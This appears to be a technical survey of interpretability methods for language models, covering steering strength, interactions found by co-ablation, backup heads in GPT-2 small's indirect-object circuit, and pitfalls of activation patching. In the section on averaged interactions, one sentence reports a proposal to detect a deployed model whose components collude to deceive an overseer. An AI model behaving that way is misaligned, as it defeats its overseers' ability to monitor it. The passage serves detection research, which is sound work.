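For directions that separate concepts, such as wealth or gender, the median p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30. It was 2.02 for both random directions and differences between randomly paired activations. Rotating the concept directions towards random ones gradually lowered p to about 2. Directions from a sparse autoencoder gave 2.19, and directions chosen to have a large effect on later layers gave 2.16.

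The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect may be larger because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions were moderately misaligned with those features.

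There are other possible explanations. For example, the network might bring activations back to their normal range after any small unusual change, without tracking individual features. A high p is not enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p also found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Steering curves

Steering promotes a concept by adding a vector to the residual stream, at a strength researchers choose. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how the output should change with strength in a simplified model without normalisation or later layers. In that model, every logit changes in proportion to the strength, but a token's probability can rise and fall as the strength increases.

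Suppose each unit of strength raises the logit of "happy" by 1 and the logit of "ecstatic" by 2, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

| Strength | Probability of "happy" | Probability of "ecstatic" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% |

As the intervention gets stronger, "happy" gains probability at first, then loses it to "ecstatic". A token's probability rises as long as its logit grows faster than the average growth rate across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average increases with the strength of the intervention, so most tokens' probabilities peak and then decline. The combined probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

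The model's overall prediction error is U-shaped when plotted against steering strength near zero. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error on its training data, so a small change in either direction increases the error roughly in proportion to the square of the strength. In a real transformer, normalisation limits the effect of very strong steering. Once the added vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream, the output no longer depends on the prompt and the error levels off.

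Taimeskhanov and colleagues found these patterns in eleven language models, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. The curves for concepts were mostly S-shaped, except in some cases where punctuation became the most likely output. Even if the logits change linearly, a probability can follow a bump or an S-shape, so the shape of a response depends on the output measure as well as on the network.

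Comparing settings at a single steering strength can also be misleading. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models towards or away from refusing requests, both in ordinary chat and when they worked as agents with tools. Earlier work had summarised the difference by dividing the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat. In all five combinations of model and steering goal that Pinto scored, this ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108.

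Pinto therefore compared the strengths at which steering reached half of its full effect. Llama needed somewhat more steering as an agent than in chat (5.9 units versus 4.8), while Gemma-3-12B needed 62% as much as in chat. The Llama result is less certain because its confidence interval included zero when Pinto left out the highest strengths.

Fitted midpoints can mislead too. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B, running as an agent, towards refusal, the response rose almost to its maximum at strength 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where the model's output had become incoherent. The agent needed 20.4 units more steering than the chat model according to the fitted midpoints, but 3.6 units less according to the points where the measured responses crossed one half. Pinto excluded this case from the main results.

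### Responses to changes in the training data

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider changes to the training data distribution instead of to an activation, such as adding a little more computer code. They define a component's susceptibility as its first-order response to such a change. To estimate it without retraining, they sample small variations of the trained weights and calculate the covariance between the component's effect on the overall loss and the difference in loss between the new and old data. After standardisation, a negative susceptibility for a single token suggests that the component helps predict that token, and a positive one suggests that the component suppresses it. In a transformer with 3 million weights, the pattern of susceptibilities separated induction heads from heads that predict common sequences of tokens. Because the measure is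 first-order, it does not show how the response would change with a larger shift in the data.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, pointed out that this framework does not address whether a response is reproducible when training continues. Truong tested a different intervention, a temporary increase in weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), on small transformers learning modular addition. After 500 steps, responses varied much less between repeated runs from the same checkpoint than between checkpoints (reliability 0.934). Fifteen measurements of the network's internal state helped predict these responses within a training run, but they did not reliably identify checkpoints from other runs that would respond in the same way. They improved the matching by 16.1%, and 30% of placebo versions did at least as well.

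## Interactions found by ablating components together

To learn whether a network can function without two components at once, a researcher has to ablate both and compare the damage with what the separate ablations predict. Changing the dose of one component shows only how later components respond to it.

### Interactions of every order

Write e(M) for the damage from ablating a set of components M together, which is the intact model's output minus its output after the ablation. For components A and B, the interaction is the damage that their separate effects leave unexplained:

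I(A, B) = e(AB) − e(A) − e(B)

With three components, the researcher also subtracts the interactions of the three pairs, which gives

I(A, B, C) = e(ABC) − e(AB) − e(AC) − e(BC) + e(A) + e(B) + e(C)

The same procedure, known as inclusion-exclusion or the Möbius transform, works for larger sets. It can also be reversed, so the damage from ablating any set equals the sum of its members' single effects and all the interactions among them.

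For the smooth OR function y = a + b − ab at a = b = 1, only removing both inputs lowers the output, from 1 to 0, so the interaction is 1. Adding a third redundant input gives y = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). If all three inputs are 1, removing one or two of them changes nothing, but removing all three lowers y to 0. Every pairwise interaction is zero and the three-way interaction is 1, so testing every pair would not reveal the effect.

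Finding every interaction among n components takes 2ⁿ runs, one for each subset. This means 1,024 runs for 10 heads, about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Testing only groups of up to three of those 144 heads would still take nearly 500,000 runs. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest a check that needs far fewer runs: ablate a group of heads together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone. If the two differ, some of the heads interact, but the check doesn't show which ones. A match is weaker evidence that the heads don't interact, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

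### The same interaction with opposite signs

Papers differ on the sign of an interaction. Gong and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the damage from removing components, as above. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain from adding components to a network that lacks them. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) does the same for learned features (this PIE is unrelated to the pure indirect effect). *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) divides the joint damage by the sum of the separate damages.

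| Measure | Used by | OR, y = a + b − ab | AND, y = ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing both, minus the separate damages | Gong and colleagues, Vaidyanathan and colleagues | +1 | −1 |
| Gain from adding both, minus the separate gains | Aghilar and colleagues, Chen, He and Mesgarani | −1 | +1 |
| Damage from removing both, divided by the separate damages | Kendiukhov | 1 ÷ 0 | 0.5 |

Even within one paper, the OR function can have interactions of opposite sign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' INT, which compares a single component with everything that bypasses it, is −1, but their interaction between two ablated components is +1.

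### Ablating each candidate twice

Gong and colleagues avoid the full search by starting from a set of components that the researcher already knows about, such as the three name movers. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much more every other head matters once this primary set is gone:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate each candidate as well, and record the further change.
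3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

A dormant backup scores highly because it has a small effect in step 1 and a large one in step 2, while a head that has the same effect in both steps scores zero. The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability under the intact model, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer.

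Gong and colleagues prove that without step 2, some backups are indistinguishable from irrelevant components. Suppose q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is removed, and the output is q + (1 − q)b, where b is the backup's activation. This equals q + b − qb, the smooth OR function again. Consider another component, n, that has the same activation as b but never affects the output. While q is 1, ablating either b or n leaves the output unchanged, and the output's derivative with respect to each is zero. Any score that depends only on a component's own activation, derivative and ablation effect therefore gives b and n the same value. Once q is 0, ablating b lowers the output by 1, while ablating n still has no effect.

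The proof applies only to scores that measure one component at a time. Other measurements of the intact model can still give evidence of the backup. For example, the mixed derivative with respect to q and b is −1, and a real backup may attend to the same tokens as the components it can replace.

A second proof shows that the comparison captures interactions of every order. The further damage from ablating a head u after a primary set S is e(S and u) − e(S). Both terms are sums of single effects and interactions, and those that don't involve u cancel. This leaves u's single effect, which step 1 measures, plus all its interactions with one or more members of S. Subtracting the single effect leaves only the interactions. With three name movers, each other head has seven of these: three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way. For the 141 other heads, conditional co-ablation takes 283 runs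 besides the one on the intact model. Measuring only the pairwise interactions takes 567, and measuring all seven separately would take 1,135.

Because the method measures only the sum of the interactions, it doesn't show which name mover is involved, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel. The final score also compares the sizes of two effects and ignores their directions. If removing the primary set changed a head's effect from −1 to +1, the score would be zero even though the effect had changed by 2.

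### Recovering the backup name movers

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method ranks Wang and colleagues' eight backups above the other 133 candidate heads. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate. A random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Score | Model state it uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
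| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| GradDrop, the best intact-model attribution score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Attribution patching, difference | Both | 0.911 |
| GradDrop, difference | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Ablation effect, ratio instead of difference | Both | 0.984 |

Comparing the two states matters much more than how the effect is measured, since even the difference between gradient estimates works well. The top of the ranking is less accurate than an AUC of 0.941 might suggest. Four of the eight highest-scoring heads are documented backups, as are six of the top 20.

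The test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their response to ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set without ablating any name mover. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer in the intact model. Five heads qualified, three of them documented backups, and the method recovered this set with an AUC of 0.983. One of the other two, head 11.6, is the unlisted head that Ahmad and colleagues had found to respond to the name movers' dose.

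However, two signals from the intact model identified the documented backups about as well, without ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name gave 0.96. These rankings compare heads with one another or use knowledge of the task, so they don't contradict the proof.

The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt task performance and changed the model's output. Removing these sets first gave an average AUC of only 0.40, while removing just one of the real name movers first gave 0.94.

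To check that the top eight heads take part in the repair, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze these heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the random sets varied widely. GradDrop's top eight produced a fall of 1.36 even though none of them are documented backups, so a larger fall doesn't mean a better list of backups. Copy suppression may explain part of such results, because a frozen head like 10.7 keeps suppressing the answer at full strength.

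The documented backup heads also provide only about half of the compensation from other heads when the name movers are ablated. Ablation removed the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52, but the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups' contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39.

### Results on eight other models

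No other model has a documented set of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a less direct test on eight models with 160 million to 8 billion weights. The task was to continue repeated sequences of random tokens. They took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set, used each method to choose ten more heads, and ablated all 14.

Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as ablating ten random heads. The ratio averaged 6.70 across model families, compared with 6.86 for GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, and 6.59 for plain attribution patching. A head can score well on this test if it matters for the task at all, even if it already mattered before the primary set was removed, so the test can't show that ablating twice is necessary in these models.

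A separate experiment in GPT-2 small compared the scores with the damage caused by freezing individual heads, for four kinds of primary set. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. The evidence for the method is strong for the name movers and their backups but much weaker elsewhere.

### Ablating the circuit and everything outside it

Interactions between large groups of components can make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts and replaced the outputs of groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small with the same heads' outputs on sentences with unrelated names.

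| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both overall and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. If the two groups' effects added up, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. The actual drop is about 2.52 smaller, so the interaction is about −2.52. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, pushing the model towards the wrong name.

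This affects faithfulness, the usual test of whether a circuit explains a behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance survives. Chen, He and Mesgarani, for example, use the formula

(circuit alone − everything ablated) / (intact model − everything ablated)

Applying this formula to the table gives (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61, so the circuit appears to account for 61% of the behaviour. But removing the circuit from the intact model causes a fall of 4.75, which is 129% of 3.68. The difference between these two percentages is due entirely to the interaction. The outside heads score −0.29 by the same formula, so the two groups' scores add up to 0.32 instead of 1.

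The 1.44 is the sum of the 118 heads' individual effects and all the interactions among those heads, so choosing the heads with the highest individual scores doesn't guarantee the most faithful circuit of a given size. Because a faithfulness test always leaves the circuit intact, it can't show what the outside heads do when the circuit is damaged.

A completeness test checks whether a circuit responds to losing some of its heads as the full model does. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from a circuit without backups, its response differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the name movers' removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18. Only one of these heads was a documented backup, so a circuit can respond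 much as the full model does without containing the right heads.

### Separating redundancy from synergy

The sign of a pairwise interaction doesn't always reveal how two components are related. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 were negative, as expected in a chain where each head depends on the other's signal. The interactions between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers were all positive. For example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62. Head 10.7 therefore also depends on 8.6, and their interaction is positive because 10.7's own effect is harmful, not because the two heads can replace each other.

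Positive interactions sometimes indicate overlapping functions. On the greater-than task, ablating MLP 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Aghilar and colleagues replace the single number with three, all calculated from how much a component adds to each possible combination of the others. Its unique contribution is the smallest of these gains. Its redundancy is the gain when all the other components are absent, minus the smallest gain. Its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain when all the others are absent. In the OR function of two inputs, a and b, a adds 1 if b is absent and nothing if b is present, so it has a redundancy of 1 and no synergy. In the AND function, a adds 1 only if b is present, so it has a synergy of 1 and no redundancy.

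The paper's main theorem concerns a function of three random bits that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing two of the bits doesn't help predict the output, because the third can always reverse it. Standard pairwise scores for this function are either zero or misleading values of ±¼, whereas the new method gives each bit a synergy of ½ and nothing else. A three-way interaction computed by inclusion-exclusion would also be nonzero, so the theorem shows a limit of pairwise scores, not of interaction scores in general.

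On IOI, Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads. Induction and S-inhibition heads showed synergy (0.383) and almost no redundancy (0.003), which agrees with the negative interactions above. The one pair of a duplicate-token head and an induction head showed only redundancy (0.226). Pairs of name movers showed more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), although the paper describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant. The ten heads included none of the eight backups, so the test could not detect the best-known redundancy in the circuit. Each pair's figures are maxima over 256 combinations of the other eight heads, so one unusual combination can determine them.

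Chen, He and Mesgarani use synergy to choose which learned features to keep in a circuit of limited size. They raise a borderline feature's score if it works better together with a sample of eight features already chosen. On indirect object identification (IOI) in Llama-3.2-1B, this lowered the error of a 50-feature circuit from 1.33 to 1.22, but it made no difference with 200 features. The method raises scores only for features that complement each other, so it would not help select a redundant backup.

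### Interactions averaged over data

MacLeod and colleagues define interactions over a distribution of inputs instead of one chosen replacement. In their Generalized Cumulant Product Decomposition (GCPD), the average interaction between two parts of the input is

K(X, Y) = (average output on real inputs) − (average output when X and Y come from separate inputs)

For the product xy, K is the ordinary covariance of x and y. For the OR function, suppose a and b are fair coin flips that always agree. The average output is ½, but it would be ¾ if the coins were independent, so K is ½ − ¾ = −¼. If the coins are independent, K is zero, even though the function is the same. K therefore depends on the data as well as the function, and it can miss redundancy between inputs that vary independently.

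A companion method, the Generalized Wick Product Decomposition (GWPD), measures the interaction on a single input by subtracting the average output and each part's separate contribution from the output. For xy, the remainder is the product of the two parts' deviations from their means, minus their covariance. MacLeod and colleagues suggest that an interaction absent from supervised data could be a sign that a deployed model is behaving in a new way, perhaps because its components are colluding to deceive an overseer. The proposal is mathematical and includes no tests on trained models.

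### A single-cell model with little synergy

Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. One experiment ablated eight groups of three learned features, most of them from the same biological pathway, and measured the responses of features in layer 17. On average, the joint effect was 74% of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 59% for triples. Of 5,000 responses to the triples, only seven were larger than the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is highly redundant, that the redundancy increases as more features are removed, and that there is no synergy.

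The data don't establish this. An AND function produces a joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects, and the three features in each group came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so they could be successive steps in one chain. OR-type redundancy would make the joint effect larger than the sum, which Kendiukhov counts as synergy.

The ratio is also biased downwards because it adds the absolute sizes of the separate effects. Two effects of +1 and −1 that add perfectly, for example, give a ratio of 0. The fall from 74% to 59% does not require a three-way interaction. If the three features have equal effects, pairwise interactions of the measured size would alone lower the triple's ratio to 48%.

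### Whether damage recruits the backups

The proportional responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured suggest that later heads were already reacting to the name movers before any ablation. The name "backup" suggests instead that these heads stay inactive until the name movers fail, and Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant heads that wake up.

Gong and colleagues' own measurements partly support Ahmad and colleagues. The backups already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference before anything is ablated. When the name movers' outputs were reduced in four equal steps, the size of the backups' outputs rose almost linearly, with no threshold, to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150 times its original value. But these are averages over heads and prompts, and abrupt switches at different points would also average out to a smooth rise.

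Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results fit neither account well. The table shows how much ablating each backup lowers the logit difference, both with the name movers intact and with them ablated.

| Backup head | Resembles a name mover | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.177 | 0.274 |
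| 9.7 | No | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely interact with them. More than half of the summed change comes from head 11.2, which hurts task performance in the intact model but improves it when the name movers are ablated.

The choice of ablation probably doesn't explain the difference from Gong and colleagues' results. They normally set activations to zero, but their method still had an AUC of 0.961 when they instead substituted activations from other inputs. The output measure is a more likely reason, because their score includes changes across the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup's effect lay along the difference between the two names. A head can therefore score highly even if its effect on the logit difference stays the same. A head's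 direct contribution can also grow without its total effect growing, if later heads compensate for that head as well.

Researchers would need a response curve for each head on individual prompts to decide between the two accounts. They could weaken the name movers in small steps, from their normal activations to the midpoint between their activations on two matched sentences, where they no longer distinguish the names. At each step they would record how strongly each backup head attends to the right name and how much it adds to the logit difference. They would then repeat the runs with the other backup heads and the copy-suppression heads frozen, since one head's response can hide another's.

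If a head starts compensating only after the name movers have lost much of their signal, its curve should be flat near the intact state and bend upwards after that point. If it responds to any loss, the curve should rise from the first small step. A head whose curve stays flat throughout, as 10.10's might, would be a weaker name mover working in parallel with the others rather than a backup.

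## Conditions for trusting a measured response

Every intervention risks putting the network in a state that no sentence produces, because the altered activation enters a network that learned to process other values. If weakening the name movers did this, the response curve of a backup head would tell us little about how the head normally behaves. Even an activation that looks natural can change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use, and an effect found on one set of prompts may not appear on another.

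### Does the altered activation resemble natural ones?

A patched state often falls outside the network's natural range, even when every part of it comes from a real input. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first neuron's value from the state (1, 0) into the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the neurons' axes avoids this problem. Patching individual neurons is therefore guaranteed to stay within the natural range only if every combination of their natural values can occur. Related components rarely vary that independently. If two heads both respond to a repeated name, for example, patching one of them can produce a combination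 of activations that no sentence produces.

Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence for three common methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One method adds the difference between two groups' average activations to an activation. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction or subspace so that copying the activation along it from another run changes the output as predicted. All three produced activations that were further from the natural distribution than a comparison sample of natural activations.

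Whether an unnatural combination of activations matters depends on the claim. If a later layer uses only the sign of a number, replacing 3 with 0.5 changes nothing after that layer, even if 0.5 never naturally occurs alongside the other activations. Grant and colleagues consider such a divergence harmless for claims about the output, but it could still mislead a researcher who measures the response before that layer.

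Grant and colleagues' main example of a harmful divergence is a small network that outputs "A" if any of three hidden neurons is active. Its natural states (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The first two neurons detect the class-A states. The third computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 in all four states. Subtracting the class-B average from the class-A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third neuron now activates at 0.5, the other two stay at 0, and the network outputs "A". The intervention produces the expected output, but through a neuron that never fires on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway.

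To confirm the diagnosis, they move the altered state to the nearest point between the two class-A states, and the network stops outputting "A". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average of natural states need not behave like a natural state. The nearest point here is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three neurons, so any state moved there would lose its effect.

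Some divergences change the output only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third class, C, to the same network. The altered state switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, but natural states switch only when it exceeds 1.25. An experiment that used only weak context signals would not reveal this difference.

One proposed test checks whether an altered state diverges from natural states in a harmful way. The researcher finds the natural states closest to the altered one, estimates the directions in which they vary, and isolates the part of the altered state that those directions can't account for. The researcher then adds this part to many other natural states. If the measured response barely changes in any of them, the divergence is probably harmless, although the test covers only the contexts the researcher tries.

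For interventions that involve training, such as DAS, one remedy is the counterfactual latent loss, a penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the variables under study. In the 7-billion-weight model, a small penalty reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In a synthetic task, it cut the average distance to natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the trained directions transferred better to new classes. But the penalty applies equally to harmful and harmless divergence, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. It also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which may not exist.

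### Separating lost information from a bad replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value does, either by making later components treat the input as a different one or by giving them contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

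a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a constant a, and L is the loss between the two. Gradient descent, starting from the component's average activation, finds a*, the constant that minimizes the average loss. Because a constant carries no information about the individual input, fixing the component at a* removes everything it conveyed about that input. The average loss at a* is provably the lowest that any replacement chosen independently of the input can achieve.

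Two invented examples show how the usual ablations can overstate the damage. In both, a is +1 or −1 equally often, and the normal output is always 1. The table gives the average squared error.

| Output | Mean or zero ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = a² | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y = ab, where b always equals a | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first example, the output doesn't depend on the sign of *a*, but mean ablation sets *a* to 0, a value it never takes. In the second, resampling makes *a* inconsistent with *b* half the time.

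On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation also agreed best with patching from prompts with unrelated names, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for resample and mean ablation. Most of the damage from a standard ablation of a typical component in this task therefore comes from the replacement value.

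However, a* may itself be a value that the component never produces. The search could even select one that activates a hidden pathway, if that lowers the loss. Optimal ablation is a better measure than other ablations of how well the model can perform without a component. But it gives a low score to any component that others can replace, so it can't reveal redundancy.

### Does the intervention act through the mechanism the model uses?

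An intervention can have the predicted effect without acting on the model's own mechanism. Makelov and colleagues (2023) described a case of this in subspace patching, which copies only part of a state, and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which analyses the original example in detail.

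The example is a linear network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units are h = (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0, so only the third transmits x to the output. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

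| What the patch copies | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) sets h₁ + h₂ to 5 and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is 5, as if the patch had copied h₃, but h₃ still has its old value. The patch uses variation in a unit that the output ignores to activate a unit that is normally inactive.

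Makelov and colleagues test for this by removing the part of a direction that the output weights map to zero and patching along the remainder. If most of the effect disappears, they consider the direction illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to h₃, the correct direction, and find that the direction loses 80% of its effect, with the output reaching only 1.8. They conclude that the test can reject a correct direction.

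The 80% figure depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. The remainder has a length of 0.45, so patching along it without rescaling copies a fifth of the difference between the runs in that direction. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescaled the remainder to length 1, and they expect this to make the loss larger. In this example, rescaling removes the loss. The hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The same happens for the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0), so the test rejects both directions without rescaling and accepts both with it. This is partly because the toy network has a single output, which leaves only one possible remainder. An MLP layer outputs hundreds of numbers, so the test could be more informative there.

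Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that natural activations usually vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can include a component in those directions. They would treat a well-supported case of this as evidence of latent structure in the network. They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, where the directions found in MLP layers produced the predicted answer on IOI in at most 4.2% of cases.

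*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites other figures from the final version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. Patching one MLP direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP layer raised it by 8%. The two sets of figures are compatible, because the right answer usually still has the higher logit after the difference is halved. The whole-layer result suggests that the MLP normally contributes little of this signal, so the effect of patching the direction is poor evidence that the model uses that direction.

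### How training an intervention inflates its effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz use the effect of patching the whole state, which involves no training, as a reference for every trained intervention at the same site. Patching only a trained part of the state often has a larger effect.

Let Δ be the difference between the states in the two runs, and w the gradient of the output with respect to the state. To first order, patching the whole state changes the output by w · Δ, and patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

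e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others have a negative total effect. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), for example, patching the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. Patching along the halfway direction moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the change of input doesn't affect. The larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the halfway direction isolates the variable more cleanly, although training that rewards a larger effect will favour it.

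Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in 14 models, from 124 million to 32 billion weights. They first patched the last layer's state at the last position, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss exceeded this effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed it. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained from the same starting directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the median result differed from it by 3.0%.

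They then mapped six small models at every second layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 of the sites, DAS had a significant effect although patching the whole state did not, either alone or together with one other region of the sentence. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the total. Much of DAS's extra effect over whole-state patching depended on changes in where later heads attend. Freezing the attention weights removed 58% of this extra effect but kept 90% of the effect of whole-state patching.

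The comparison is a limited test of mechanism. It measures only the size of an effect, so it would not detect the misleading direction in the toy network, which has exactly the same effect as patching all three units. A site can also have no whole-state effect because two or more other sites can replace it, and testing one additional region would not reveal this.

### Does the attribution score describe the same intervention?

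A gradient-based score estimates the effect of a particular intervention, such as setting an activation to zero or to its average. Comparing the score with the measured effect of a different intervention can make a good estimate look poor.

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured this in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The wiring comes from anatomical maps of the fly's brain, and training on videos set the remaining parameters. The model's connections fall into 604 classes according to the types of cell they link, which is few enough to test them all. Dhawan tested each class in ten trained versions of the model by replacing the current through that class with its average over other videos. The table compares the results with gradient scores. The rank correlations are for the model's response to a moving pattern of stripes. The last column also averages over a second behaviour.

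| Method | Replacement that the score assumes | Rank correlation with measured effects | Share of the true top 20 in the score's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Average current | 0.884 | 66% |
| First-order | Zero | 0.190 | 49% |
| Integrated Gradients | Average current | 0.565 | 51% |
| Integrated Gradients | Zero | 0.122 | 44% |

A score that assumes connections are set to zero will overrate those with large, steady currents if the intervention sets them to their averages instead. For example, if a connection carries a current of 10 that varies by 1, setting it to zero removes 10, but setting it to its average removes only the variation. When Dhawan tested the zero-based score against setting connections to zero, the rank correlation was 0.900.

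Scores with the wrong baseline still found many of the important connections. The mismatched first-order score ranked a connection from the true top 20 above one from outside it 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the matched score. This measure is lenient because 584 of the 604 classes are outside the top 20, and even the matched score missed about seven of the top 20.

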